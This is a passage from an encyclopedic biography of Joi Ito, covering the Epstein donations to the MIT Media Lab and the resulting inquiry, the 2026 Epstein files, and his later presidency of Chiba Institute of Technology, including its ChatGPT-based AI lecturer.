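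Lloyd raised his share of the donations himself. In 2012 he deliberately did not tell MIT that Epstein was the donor, though one of Epstein's assistants gave the name to an MIT fundraiser about a week later. The lab therefore received $525,000 under Ito over about four years, less than one per cent of its budget for 2018 alone. Ito hoped for far more, but Epstein did not fund his proposals for a research centre on deception in evolution, a professorship named after Minsky, a $12 million fellowship programme in "antidisciplinary science", or $1.5 million of work on whether plants communicate.

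Epstein also put money into Ito's own ventures outside MIT. The lawyers counted $250,000 in a company set up to commercialise MIT technology and $1 million in a $9 million investment fund that Ito managed. Ito gave the total as $1.2 million. Basken's *MIT Media Lab director quits over 'hidden ties to Epstein'* reports that Ito admitted receiving $1.7 million, which is about the sum of that total and the lab's $525,000. In January 2018 Ito asked Epstein for another $5 million to $15 million for a further fund, but Epstein did not invest.

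The disputed $7.5 million came from Leon Black, an investor, who gave $5.5 million, and Bill Gates, who gave $2 million, according to *Epstein had closer ties to MIT Media Lab than previously reported* (2019). Ito described the Gates gift in an email as "directed" by Epstein, and the lab's development director, Peter Cohen, wrote that the records would not name Epstein as the impetus. Gates's representatives denied that Epstein was involved. Black had not said whether Epstein asked him to give. The emails are good evidence that the lab believed Epstein had secured the money, but Epstein had reason to exaggerate his influence over rich friends. Axios' *MIT Media Lab director resigns over financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein* (2019) reported "more than $8 million of donations from him", which is wrong, since the lawyers found no sign that Gates or Black had passed on Epstein's own money.

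### Visits and warnings

Epstein visited the MIT campus at least nine times between June 2013 and April 2017, mostly at Ito's invitation. He toured laboratories and discussed research with professors, sometimes accompanied by one or two female assistants who looked to be in their twenties. On one visit he met two students who led the lab's work on digital currency. The lawyers found no evidence that anyone in MIT's central administration knew of the visits.

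Many people at the lab did know, and some objected. Staff called Epstein "Voldemort" or "he who must not be named". During Minsky's memorial at the lab in March 2016, Ito had Epstein wait in his office, out of sight of the guests. In December 2017 an assistant passed on a colleague's request that Ito meet Epstein somewhere else. Ito answered that the colleague "can have input but she shouldn't be deciding". However, he stopped the visits after staff complained to him in person.

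In November 2018 the Miami Herald published an investigation of Epstein's lenient plea deal. Ito told friends and family that he was no longer meeting Epstein or seeking his support, but the lawyers found that Ito kept cultivating him as a donor into 2019. In February 2019 the lab's staff began returning a $25,000 gift from Epstein before telling Ito. One of them wrote to Ito that the lab had just given its Disobedience Award to founders of the #MeToo movement and that keeping the money would make it look hypocritical. Ito agreed to return it and apologised to Epstein.

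### August and September 2019

Federal authorities arrested Epstein on sex-trafficking charges in July 2019, and he died in jail on 10 August. The evening before, Ito had told Ethan Zuckerman, who ran the lab's Center for Civic Media, about the gifts, the visits and the investments. In *On me, and the Media Lab*, Zuckerman (2019) recalled refusing Ito's 2014 offer to introduce him to Epstein and urging Ito not to meet Epstein either. After Ito's disclosure, Zuckerman told him that he would move his work out of the lab by May 2020.

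Ito apologised publicly on 15 August in *My apology regarding Jeffrey Epstein*, which acknowledged the gifts and investments but gave no amounts. He took responsibility for an "error in judgment", promised to match the donations with money raised for groups that help trafficking survivors, and said he would return the money Epstein had invested in his funds. He also wrote that he had never seen any evidence of the acts prosecutors accused Epstein of.

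Zuckerman's decision became public on 20 August. The next day J. Nathan Matias, a visiting scholar who studied ways to protect women and other vulnerable people from abuse online, announced that he was leaving too. In *Leaving the MIT Media Lab*, Matias (2019) wrote that he could not do such work with integrity from a place with ties to Epstein. About a week later Ito's friends and colleagues published a letter supporting him. Roughly 250 people signed it, including Lessig, according to Köver and Fanta in *NPP 184 with Lawrence Lessig*.

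At a lab meeting on 4 September, Ito gave the figures of $525,000 and $1.2 million. Negroponte defended the original decision to accept the money and said that, if he could wind back the clock, "I would still say, 'Take it.'" He later said he would not have condoned accepting it if the lab had known of the trafficking allegations.

Two days after the meeting, The New Yorker published an article by Ronan Farrow based on leaked emails between Ito, Epstein and Cohen. According to The Tech's *Media Lab Director Joi Ito resigns after efforts to hide his ties* (2019), Farrow reported that MIT's donor database listed Epstein as "disqualified", that the lab took his money anyway, and that it marked the gifts as anonymous to hide their extent from the public and the university. He also reported the $7.5 million. Farrow said in WVTF's *Ronan Farrow On MIT And Jeffrey Epstein* (2019) that he had tried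 repeatedly to reach Ito and heard nothing. Ito told The New York Times that the article was "full of factual errors".

The next morning, 7 September, MIT's president, Rafael Reif, asked for an outside inquiry (*Fact-finding and action on the Media Lab*, Reif 2019). Ito resigned from MIT that afternoon. He also gave up a visiting professorship at Harvard Law School and his seats on the boards of The New York Times Company, the MacArthur Foundation, the Knight Foundation and PureTech Health, a biotechnology company. Xconomy reports that he left the Japan Society's board too. He also left the advisory council of Creative Commons (Creative Commons 2019).

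### The Goodwin Procter report

On 12 September Reif told the university that the inquiry had found that senior administrators knew about the lab's gifts from Epstein, and that he himself had signed a letter thanking Epstein for a donation in 2012 (The Tech, *Goodwin Procter investigation discovers letter signed by President Reif*, 2019).

Braceras and colleagues concluded that Ito and Lloyd, rather than MIT's central fundraisers, had driven the donations after 2008, and that Newton, Morgan and Ruiz had approved the ones to the lab. They found that Reif had no part in the approvals and did not know at the time that MIT was taking money from a convicted sex offender. But Reif had written "Epstein – Joi Ito" on the agenda of a meeting in April 2015, and in August 2019 he emailed Ruiz that he remembered conversations about the donations, though he said his recollection was probably faulty. The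 lawyers decided that any such discussion had been too brief to alert him to the nature of Epstein's crimes.

Farrow was wrong about the word "disqualified". MIT had never applied that code to Epstein or his foundations, and the code does not bar anyone from giving. Fundraisers use it for past donors who have gone quiet or lost interest. Cohen, who lost his reputation over the article, thought it had missed the larger story of the MIT vice presidents' involvement, according to Mediaite's *Former MIT Fundraising Staffer Claims Ronan Farrow's 'Botched' Epstein Reporting*. The New Yorker stood by Farrow's article.

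Ito and the lab did hide the donations from most of the university, with the help of three of MIT's most senior executives. MIT's fundraising office relabelled Epstein's gifts as anonymous, and nobody the lawyers interviewed could remember MIT doing this to any other donor who hadn't asked for it. The executive committee of MIT's governing board complained that the change had prevented all but a few people from seeing how much Epstein had given.

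MIT had no policy on controversial donors. It had considered draft rules in 2012, 2013, 2014 and 2018 and adopted none of them. The lawyers therefore found that the decision to take Epstein's money "cannot be judged to be a policy violation", but was "the result of collective and significant errors in judgment". The executives had worried about MIT's reputation and had given too little thought to the people at MIT, especially survivors of sexual abuse, who would one day learn that the money came from Epstein. They also failed to foresee that Epstein would expect to visit, given that Ito was seeking millions of dollars from him.

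New England Public Media (2020) reported that some people at MIT doubted the report's conclusions and credibility, and noted that none of the three executives the report chiefly blamed would be part of Reif's leadership team in future. The Tech (2020) pointed out that Goodwin Procter had worked for MIT before. These are reasons to be cautious about the passages that clear Reif. They matter less for Ito, because the case against him rests largely on his own emails, which the lawyers quote at length.

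### Lessig's defence of anonymity

The day after Ito resigned, Lessig published a long essay about his friend. Ito had consulted him about Epstein's money years earlier, and Lessig had considered the problem as a survivor of childhood abuse. He argued that much of the money that supports American universities comes from morally corrupt sources. In his view, a criminal who gives under his own name gains respectability, while an anonymous gift funds the research without giving him that benefit. Lessig therefore saw the secrecy, which most critics treated as the worst part of the affair, as "exactly the opposite" of a moral failing. Newton, Morgan and Ruiz had reasoned similarly.

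Lessig wrote that taking Epstein's money was a mistake "even if anonymous", because discovery would cause survivors pain, and he was ashamed that he had not told Ito so. When The New York Times ran an interview under a headline suggesting that he advised taking the money in secret, he accused the paper of defamation in *LESSIG v NYT (Archived)*.

The facts weaken even the limited defence. Epstein advertised his gifts anyway, and MIT mostly gave him access, including afternoons with distinguished scientists. Listing him as anonymous in a donor database could not undo that. Anonymity also kept the facts from people who had good reason to object, such as Zuckerman's group and the winners of the Disobedience Award. Robert Millard, who chaired the executive committee of MIT's governing board, wrote in an email to Ito in December 2016: "Anonymous not the same as secret of course." He later told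 the lawyers that a donor may ask for privacy, but an institution should not insist on secrecy. Morgan himself had advised in 2017 that MIT should assume everything would eventually become public, in which case secrecy could only postpone the harm.

Kate Manne, a philosopher at Cornell, criticized Lessig for writing nothing in his essay about the girls Epstein abused. The argument for anonymity also does not apply to the $1.25 million Epstein invested in Ito's own ventures, since no university research depended on that money.

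### The Epstein files and Ito's reply

In late 2025 and early 2026, the US Justice Department released a large collection of documents on Epstein, known as the Epstein files. They show that Ito was one of his most frequent correspondents. Jeffrey Hall, a lecturer writing for the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ, 2026), put the number of emails Ito sent Epstein at over 8,000. The New York Times counted more than 4,000 exchanged between the two, according to NDTV's *Forced To Quit Over Epstein Ties, How Joichi Ito Rebuilt His Career*. The figures conflict, perhaps because duplicates were counted differently, but both are far higher than raising half a million dollars would normally require.

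By the journalist Taro Iwata's count, the files also point to three visits by Ito to Epstein's private Caribbean island. The press had known of two in 2019. The New York Times reported that Ito had introduced Epstein to Reid Hoffman, and printed a photograph of all three on the island. Iwata noted that the files contain no proof that Ito committed any crime.

Much of this adds to what the lawyers had already found. Their report describes Ito planning a trip to the island, offering to show Epstein around Kyoto, and advising him on how to "mollify the bad press" about a lawsuit by his victims. The files reveal the scale of the friendship and provide more evidence that Ito gave Epstein introductions as well as receiving them.

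Ito (2026) responded in March with a statement, originally in Japanese, in which he also announced that he would leave two advisory roles with the Japanese government. He presented the relationship as part of a director's duty to raise funds, which "sometimes involved home visits and discussing private matters such as family". This account is true but incomplete, because he did not mention the island, the number of emails or the introductions, which the files had newly revealed.

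Ito wrote that knowledgeable people inside and outside MIT had advised him that accepting the donations was appropriate. Some had, including Negroponte and Stone. He did not mention the staff who had warned him in 2013, or Zuckerman, or what Stone had told him about Harvard. He was right that senior executives had approved the donations on conditions, but he left out that Newton had first meant to refuse the money and that he had pressed Newton to keep it.

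Ito said that he had never witnessed Epstein's "horrific conduct" or become aware of any evidence of it. Nothing reported from the files shows that he witnessed it, but his claim to have been unaware of any evidence is hard to accept as worded. In March 2013 he sent colleagues a link to a page that described the allegations of dozens of girls, and that June he told an assistant who raised the matter, "I know his history". When a colleague brought up new allegations in January 2015, he replied that they might eventually help to clear Epstein. Ito's denial may have referred only to the crimes that came to light later, or he may have meant that he disbelieved what he had read.

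Ito wrote that he had resigned voluntarily, after consulting MIT's senior administration and before the investigation began. His account of the timing is accurate by only a few hours, since Reif had ordered the inquiry that morning. He did not mention that The New Yorker had published its article the night before.

Ito relied most on the Goodwin Procter report, which he said had examined his emails with Epstein, "including personal emails", and had confirmed that he "had not violated any laws or policies". The lawyers quoted many of those emails but cautioned that they had limited access to non-MIT accounts, text messages and deleted emails. They found that no member of MIT's senior team, which did not include Ito, had broken a law, breached a policy or sought personal gain. They made no such general finding about Ito. They did find that accepting the donations violated no policy, which covers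 his part in accepting them, but they also recorded that he had taken Epstein's money for his own ventures.

He also listed three errors in recent coverage: that Epstein was a "disqualified" donor, that taking his money broke MIT's rules, and that Ito had concealed the donations from senior administrators. The report supports him on the first two. It also indicates that Ito did not conceal the donations from Newton, Morgan and Ruiz, though none of them knew about the campus visits.

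In August 2019, Ito promised to return the money Epstein had invested in his funds. He later told the lawyers that it was in escrow and that he was trying to "eject" it. The 2026 statement does not mention the investments or whether he returned the money.

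## Return to Japan and the presidency of Chiba Institute of Technology

After resigning from MIT, Ito returned to Japan, where the press had barely covered the Epstein affair. He worked as chief architect at Digital Garage, which he had helped to start in the 1990s. Within two years the Japanese government was planning to put him in charge of the staff of a new agency.

### The Digital Agency

The Digital Agency opened on 1 September 2021 to modernise the Japanese state's ageing computer systems. The government first planned to make Ito chief digital officer, the agency's top administrative post, but dropped the plan because he had taken money from Epstein, according to Jiji Press' *有識者会議に伊藤氏起用 事務方トップに一時浮上* (2021). Jiji reports that officials had been making arrangements to appoint him, so the plan was fairly advanced. But it mentions no formal offer, and the government seems to have dropped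 the plan before appointing him.

The post went to Yoko Ishikura, an academic and consultant. Kim and Nussey report in *Japan's new digital chief in copyright gaffe* that she had to apologise in her first week for putting a watermarked stock photograph on her website in breach of the seller's terms.

On 7 September the agency named Ito as one of 12 members of a panel advising on how Japan should go digital. In English, Ito calls this work the Digital Society Initiative. The chairman was Jun Murai, who had led the committee that examined Ito's doctorate. The other members included the heads of the internet companies Rakuten and Z Holdings, a prefectural governor, and Masako Wakamiya, known as the world's oldest app developer.

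The agency said it had chosen Ito for his knowledge of the internet, and stressed that the panel only gave advice. A panel member therefore had less authority than a chief digital officer, who runs an organisation. Still, the panel's suggestions went to a council that included every cabinet minister.

### The Center for Radical Transformation

In November 2021 Ito became director of the Center for Radical Transformation, a new research centre at Chiba Institute of Technology. It is also called the Henkaku Center, after the Japanese word for transformation. Digital Garage (2023) described it as Japan's first "antidisciplinary" research facility, using a word Ito had picked up at the Media Lab.

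Yoshiko Sakurai, an influential conservative journalist who had written a book with Ito in 2002, may have helped him get the job. The weekly magazine Shukan Bunshun reported that she arranged meetings between him and the university's leaders, and that she considered him "a Japanese treasure on par with Shohei Ohtani", the baseball player. FCCJ's *Tech entrepreneur Joi Ito sent thousands of emails* (2026), which repeats the story in English, describes the meetings as alleged.

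The centre's early work was mostly on "web3", internet services built on blockchains, which are shared records that no single company controls. Ito had worked on blockchains at MIT through the Digital Currency Initiative. The university has offered an introductory web3 course since the 2021 academic year. By May 2025 more than 600 people had taken it, including students from other universities and working people. The centre also issues digital certificates of what students have learned, and these certificates became the basis of its later experiment with AI.

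### Becoming president

Ito became the university's 14th president on 1 July 2023. He remained director of the centre and kept his post at Digital Garage. The company had announced the appointment the day before and promised joint projects with the university.

Chiba Institute of Technology is a private university with about 10,000 students, 17 undergraduate departments and three campuses. It is Japan's oldest private technical university and opened in 1942 as the Koa Institute of Technology, a wartime name that refers to the awakening of Asia. It is well known for its work in robotics and planetary exploration but is far less prominent than MIT. It ranked below 1,500th in Times Higher Education's 2025 world ranking.

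The university's board of trustees, chaired by Osamu Setokuma, chose Ito as president. It later said that before appointing him it had looked into his personal history and relationships, read the Goodwin Procter report, and decided that his conduct gave no cause for concern. Ito now sits on the board.

In *Chiba Institute of Technology*, his September 2023 message as president, Ito wrote that Japan urgently needed more IT engineers and did not value them enough. He wanted to raise their standing, have students apply their skills to real problems, and tie the university more closely to society through project work. These aims are close to what he had said about learning since the 1980s, but they are more modest than his writing at MIT, and a Japanese engineering school could have adopted most of them under any president.

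In 2024 the university reorganised its computing and management faculties into two new ones, each with *henkaku* in its Japanese name. Digital Garage's announcement of Ito's appointment described this plan, so it predates his presidency, though he may have influenced it as director of the centre.

The School of Design and Science is more clearly his own project. Its name recalls the Journal of Design and Science, which he founded at MIT, and it is the university's first programme taught entirely in English. He launched it at a symposium in July 2025 with seven faculty members, including Joe Austerweil and the artist Hiromi Ozaki, known as Sputniko!. Ito's announcement describes a graduate school opening in 2026, though some accounts call it an undergraduate programme that began in 2025. The university's figures fit Ito's description. The university had five graduate schools when he took office,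 and Chiba Institute of Technology (2026) reported that six admitted master's students in April 2026.

Ito also brought some of his own connections to the university. In May 2025 the university gave honorary doctorates to the King of Bhutan, Reid Hoffman and the philanthropist Laurene Powell Jobs. By then Ito held a post in a development project in Bhutan, and Hoffman had invested alongside Ito and backed Ito's AI fund. Two months later Hoffman paid for the centre's first Radical Transformation Award, worth 10 million yen (about $68,000), which went to the sound artist Christine Sun Kim.

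### The AI lecturer

In a May 2025 press release, *千葉工業大学、国内初となる「AI大学講師」を共同開発* (2025), Chiba Institute of Technology announced what it called Japan's first "AI university lecturer", a claim based on its own research. The system combines ChatGPT with a record of each student's work. The university tested it until July in the centre's web3 course, which now also covered AI and had 240 students working together online.

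The system first stores what a student does in class, including assignments, comments and questions. The university then turns these records into "verifiable credentials", a standard format for digital certificates. The issuer signs each certificate with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature to confirm who issued it and that nobody has changed it. Software passes the credentials to a customised version of ChatGPT, which bases its questions and suggestions on them.

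If a student confused two kinds of digital token in an early assignment, the AI lecturer could find the mistake in her record weeks later, while an ordinary chatbot would have no record of it unless she mentioned it. The AI lecturer could then ask why she had chosen one token over the other, or how someone else might see the problem. The university wanted the system to ask questions like these instead of just supplying answers. At the end of the course, each student was to receive a credential that summarized what they had learned and that they could show to employers.

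The university also claimed that the credentials prevent "hallucination", in which a chatbot presents invented information as fact, because the system refers only to data that the university has certified. This claim is too strong. A signature shows that a record is authentic, but ChatGPT can still misread the record or add something false when it writes the reply, and the record may contain the student's own errors. Reliable material usually makes a chatbot more accurate, but an unsigned text file would work just as well. The signature is more useful to an employer checking whether a certificate is real.

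The university planned to measure how well students understood and remembered the material, whether they got better at critical thinking, how long they studied on their own, how satisfied they were, and how many dropped out. It intended to improve the system and then offer it to universities across Japan. No results appear to be public. Even good results would be hard to interpret, because the university promised a comparison with conventional teaching but did not describe a control group. It also rebuilt the course around practical projects that year, so any improvement over earlier classes might have come from the projects.

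In late 2025 the university also began giving its staff and researchers ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's service for educational institutions, according to its newsletter (Chiba Institute of Technology, 2026). It promised university-wide teaching on generative AI for students entering in April 2026.

### Ito's views on AI and education

In the press release announcing the AI lecturer, Ito wrote that higher education was moving from acquiring knowledge to developing creative thought. He called the system a "partner" that would understand how each student thinks. He wrote that AI was only a tool to support education, and that the aim was to free teachers for more creative work. The release also included a greeting in the AI lecturer's voice, introducing it as newly appointed to the course and urging students not to fear failure.

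These remarks are consistent with "extended intelligence", his earlier idea that people should design humans and machines as one system. They are much more optimistic than "Resisting Reduction", in which he warned against managing complicated things through a few measurements. That warning seems to apply to a system that records everything a student says in class and turns it into certificates for employers. Students may take fewer risks in a discussion if they know their comments will be kept. Ito did not address this in his comment, though he wrote that the records would help students see their own progress.

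Ito has acted on his objections to standardised schooling more directly with much younger children. In 2023 he and Rizuki Matsumoto founded a non-profit to promote neurodiversity, the view that differences such as autism are part of normal human variation. In 2024 they opened a bilingual school in Tokyo for children aged three to nine, with or without such conditions, and published an introductory book on neurodiversity. Ito had said in a 2022 podcast that Japan still tried to "fix" children with these conditions, while the United States had moved towards fitting education to the child.

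Since October 2024 Ito has also been a director of Gelephu Mindfulness City, a special administrative region that Bhutan is developing, and he chairs its investment corporation. In October 2025 he joined Kazakhstan's AI council. The country's president chairs the council, and its members include the computer scientist Peter Norvig.

### The Global Startup Campus Initiative

Ito's most important government work was on the Global Startup Campus Initiative, a programme of about 64 billion yen ($407 million) to build a research and start-up campus in Tokyo with leading universities. The government hired him as an executive adviser in 2024 and later put him on the steering committee. He was an obvious choice in that he knew both start-ups and American universities, but the programme depended on partners such as MIT, which he had left in disgrace.

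In late February 2026, The New York Times reported that the government had approached MIT, Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Keio, and that all four had stepped back. NDTV, retelling the story, wrote that officials on both sides had named Ito's history with Epstein as a major concern in interviews and internal emails. Martial Hebert, a dean at Carnegie Mellon, said in 2025, "We will not be part of any project that involves Joi." Keio was reluctant even though it had awarded Ito his doctorate.

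The universities may have had other reasons too, and only Hebert's refusal is quoted by name. But Reuters' *Epstein Fallout Spills Over to Japan* (2026) pointed out that they had begun to keep their distance before the Justice Department released the thousands of emails in the Epstein files. What was known from 2019 and 2020 had been enough to deter them. A spokeswoman for Japan's cabinet secretariat said the government knew of the concerns but had not confirmed any wrongdoing by Ito and valued his knowledge. That may be a fair assessment of Ito, but the programme still had the problem that possible partners would not work with him.

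### The departures of 2026

By then, the files had been causing Ito trouble in Japan for some weeks. During the election campaign that ended on 8 February, a ruling-party politician who had once headed the Digital Agency posted a video of Ito endorsing him. The politician deleted it after it drew many hostile comments, and won his seat easily. On 23 February, the news agency Kyodo reported that DEFCON, an American hacker convention, had banned Ito and two other people over their ties to Epstein.

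On 27 February, a day after The New York Times' article, Digital Garage said, without giving a reason, that Ito would retire as an executive officer by the end of March and leave the board at the shareholders' meeting in June. On 2 March the Sankei newspaper, citing an unnamed source, reported that the government would not reappoint him to the start-up programme when his term ended that month. An official who oversaw the programme told Reuters that the government had not decided, and called Ito's expertise "vital".

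The next day, in his statement on Epstein, Ito announced that he would not seek another term because the programme's "initial objectives have reached a milestone". He said he would also leave his advisory role at the Digital Agency on 31 March to concentrate on the university. He did not cite the universities' refusals as a reason for either move, but the timing makes it hard to believe that they played no part in his decision. However, the government had continued to defend him in public, and the only evidence that it meant to drop him is Sankei's anonymous source.

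Hisashi Matsumoto, the digital minister, first said that the Digital Agency could not act on uncertain information. On 6 March, according to Particle.news' *Japan's Digital Agency Drops Probe Into Joi Ito's Epstein Document Mentions*, he said that it would neither investigate the matter nor interview Ito. Officials considered Ito's public statement sufficient, since he was leaving anyway.

### Why the university kept him

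Chiba Institute of Technology had already announced on 28 February that it would keep Ito. In *Regarding Media Coverage Concerning Our University's President* (2026), it blamed "speculative" reports and social media posts for the concern and gave two main reasons for its decision. The first was that the trustees had checked his past before choosing him and found that he had raised money "not at his sole discretion but under MIT's authorization and oversight". The second was that, when the university asked him about the recent coverage, he again said he had never known of or taken part in anything illegal or improper. The university wanted him to continue leading its work in "the AI era".

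The first reason is partly right. Senior executives at MIT had approved the donations to the Media Lab, but they had not authorised Epstein's campus visits or overseen the money he put into Ito's own ventures. The university was wrong to say that Goodwin Procter lawyers had examined "all emails" between the two men, because the lawyers had only limited access to accounts outside MIT. The trustees' original check could not have covered the files released in 2025 and 2026, and the only new step the university described was asking Ito.

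His critics in Japan mostly do not accuse him of a crime. The journalist Taro Iwata argued that a university president with other public responsibilities should explain the friendship more fully. In FCCJ's article, the lecturer Jeffrey Hall directed much of his criticism at the Japanese media, which had treated the files as a foreign story. On 20 February, for example, the public broadcaster NHK published an overview of Epstein's contacts that named no one from Japan. Yasuomi Wada, a professor of journalism at Waseda University, blamed editors' fear of lawsuits and of causing trouble.

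The university denied illegal and improper conduct, but it did not answer Iwata's question about why Ito had stayed so close to Epstein and introduced him to other people. Ito's statement three days later did not explain this either. The trustees could reasonably have argued that his work since 2021 mattered more to them than his judgement before 2019, but instead they said that they had found nothing to worry about.

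The decision has done the university little visible harm so far. According to its newsletter, the university received 160,170 applications through its general entrance examinations for 2026, about one per cent fewer than the year before, though one person can make several applications. The figure is a poor measure of the scandal's effect, because candidates sat most of the examinations before the story reached the main Japanese newspapers. In May 2026 Mitsubishi Electric signed a three-year agreement with the university to develop AI for robots, so at least one large Japanese company was willing to work with it. Partnerships with American universities may be harder to arrange, since Hebert's refusal covered any project that involved Ito.

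Ito gave the president's address at the entrance ceremony on 5 April 2026, when the university welcomed 2,846 new students, and its website still lists him as president. He remains director of the Center for Radical Transformation and keeps his posts in Bhutan, his seat on Kazakhstan's AI council and his roles at two investment firms, Neoteny and GMJP, the latter of which backs young web3 companies in Japan. An undated American Academy of Arts and Sciences biography also lists him as a board member of Safecast, the radiation-mapping group.
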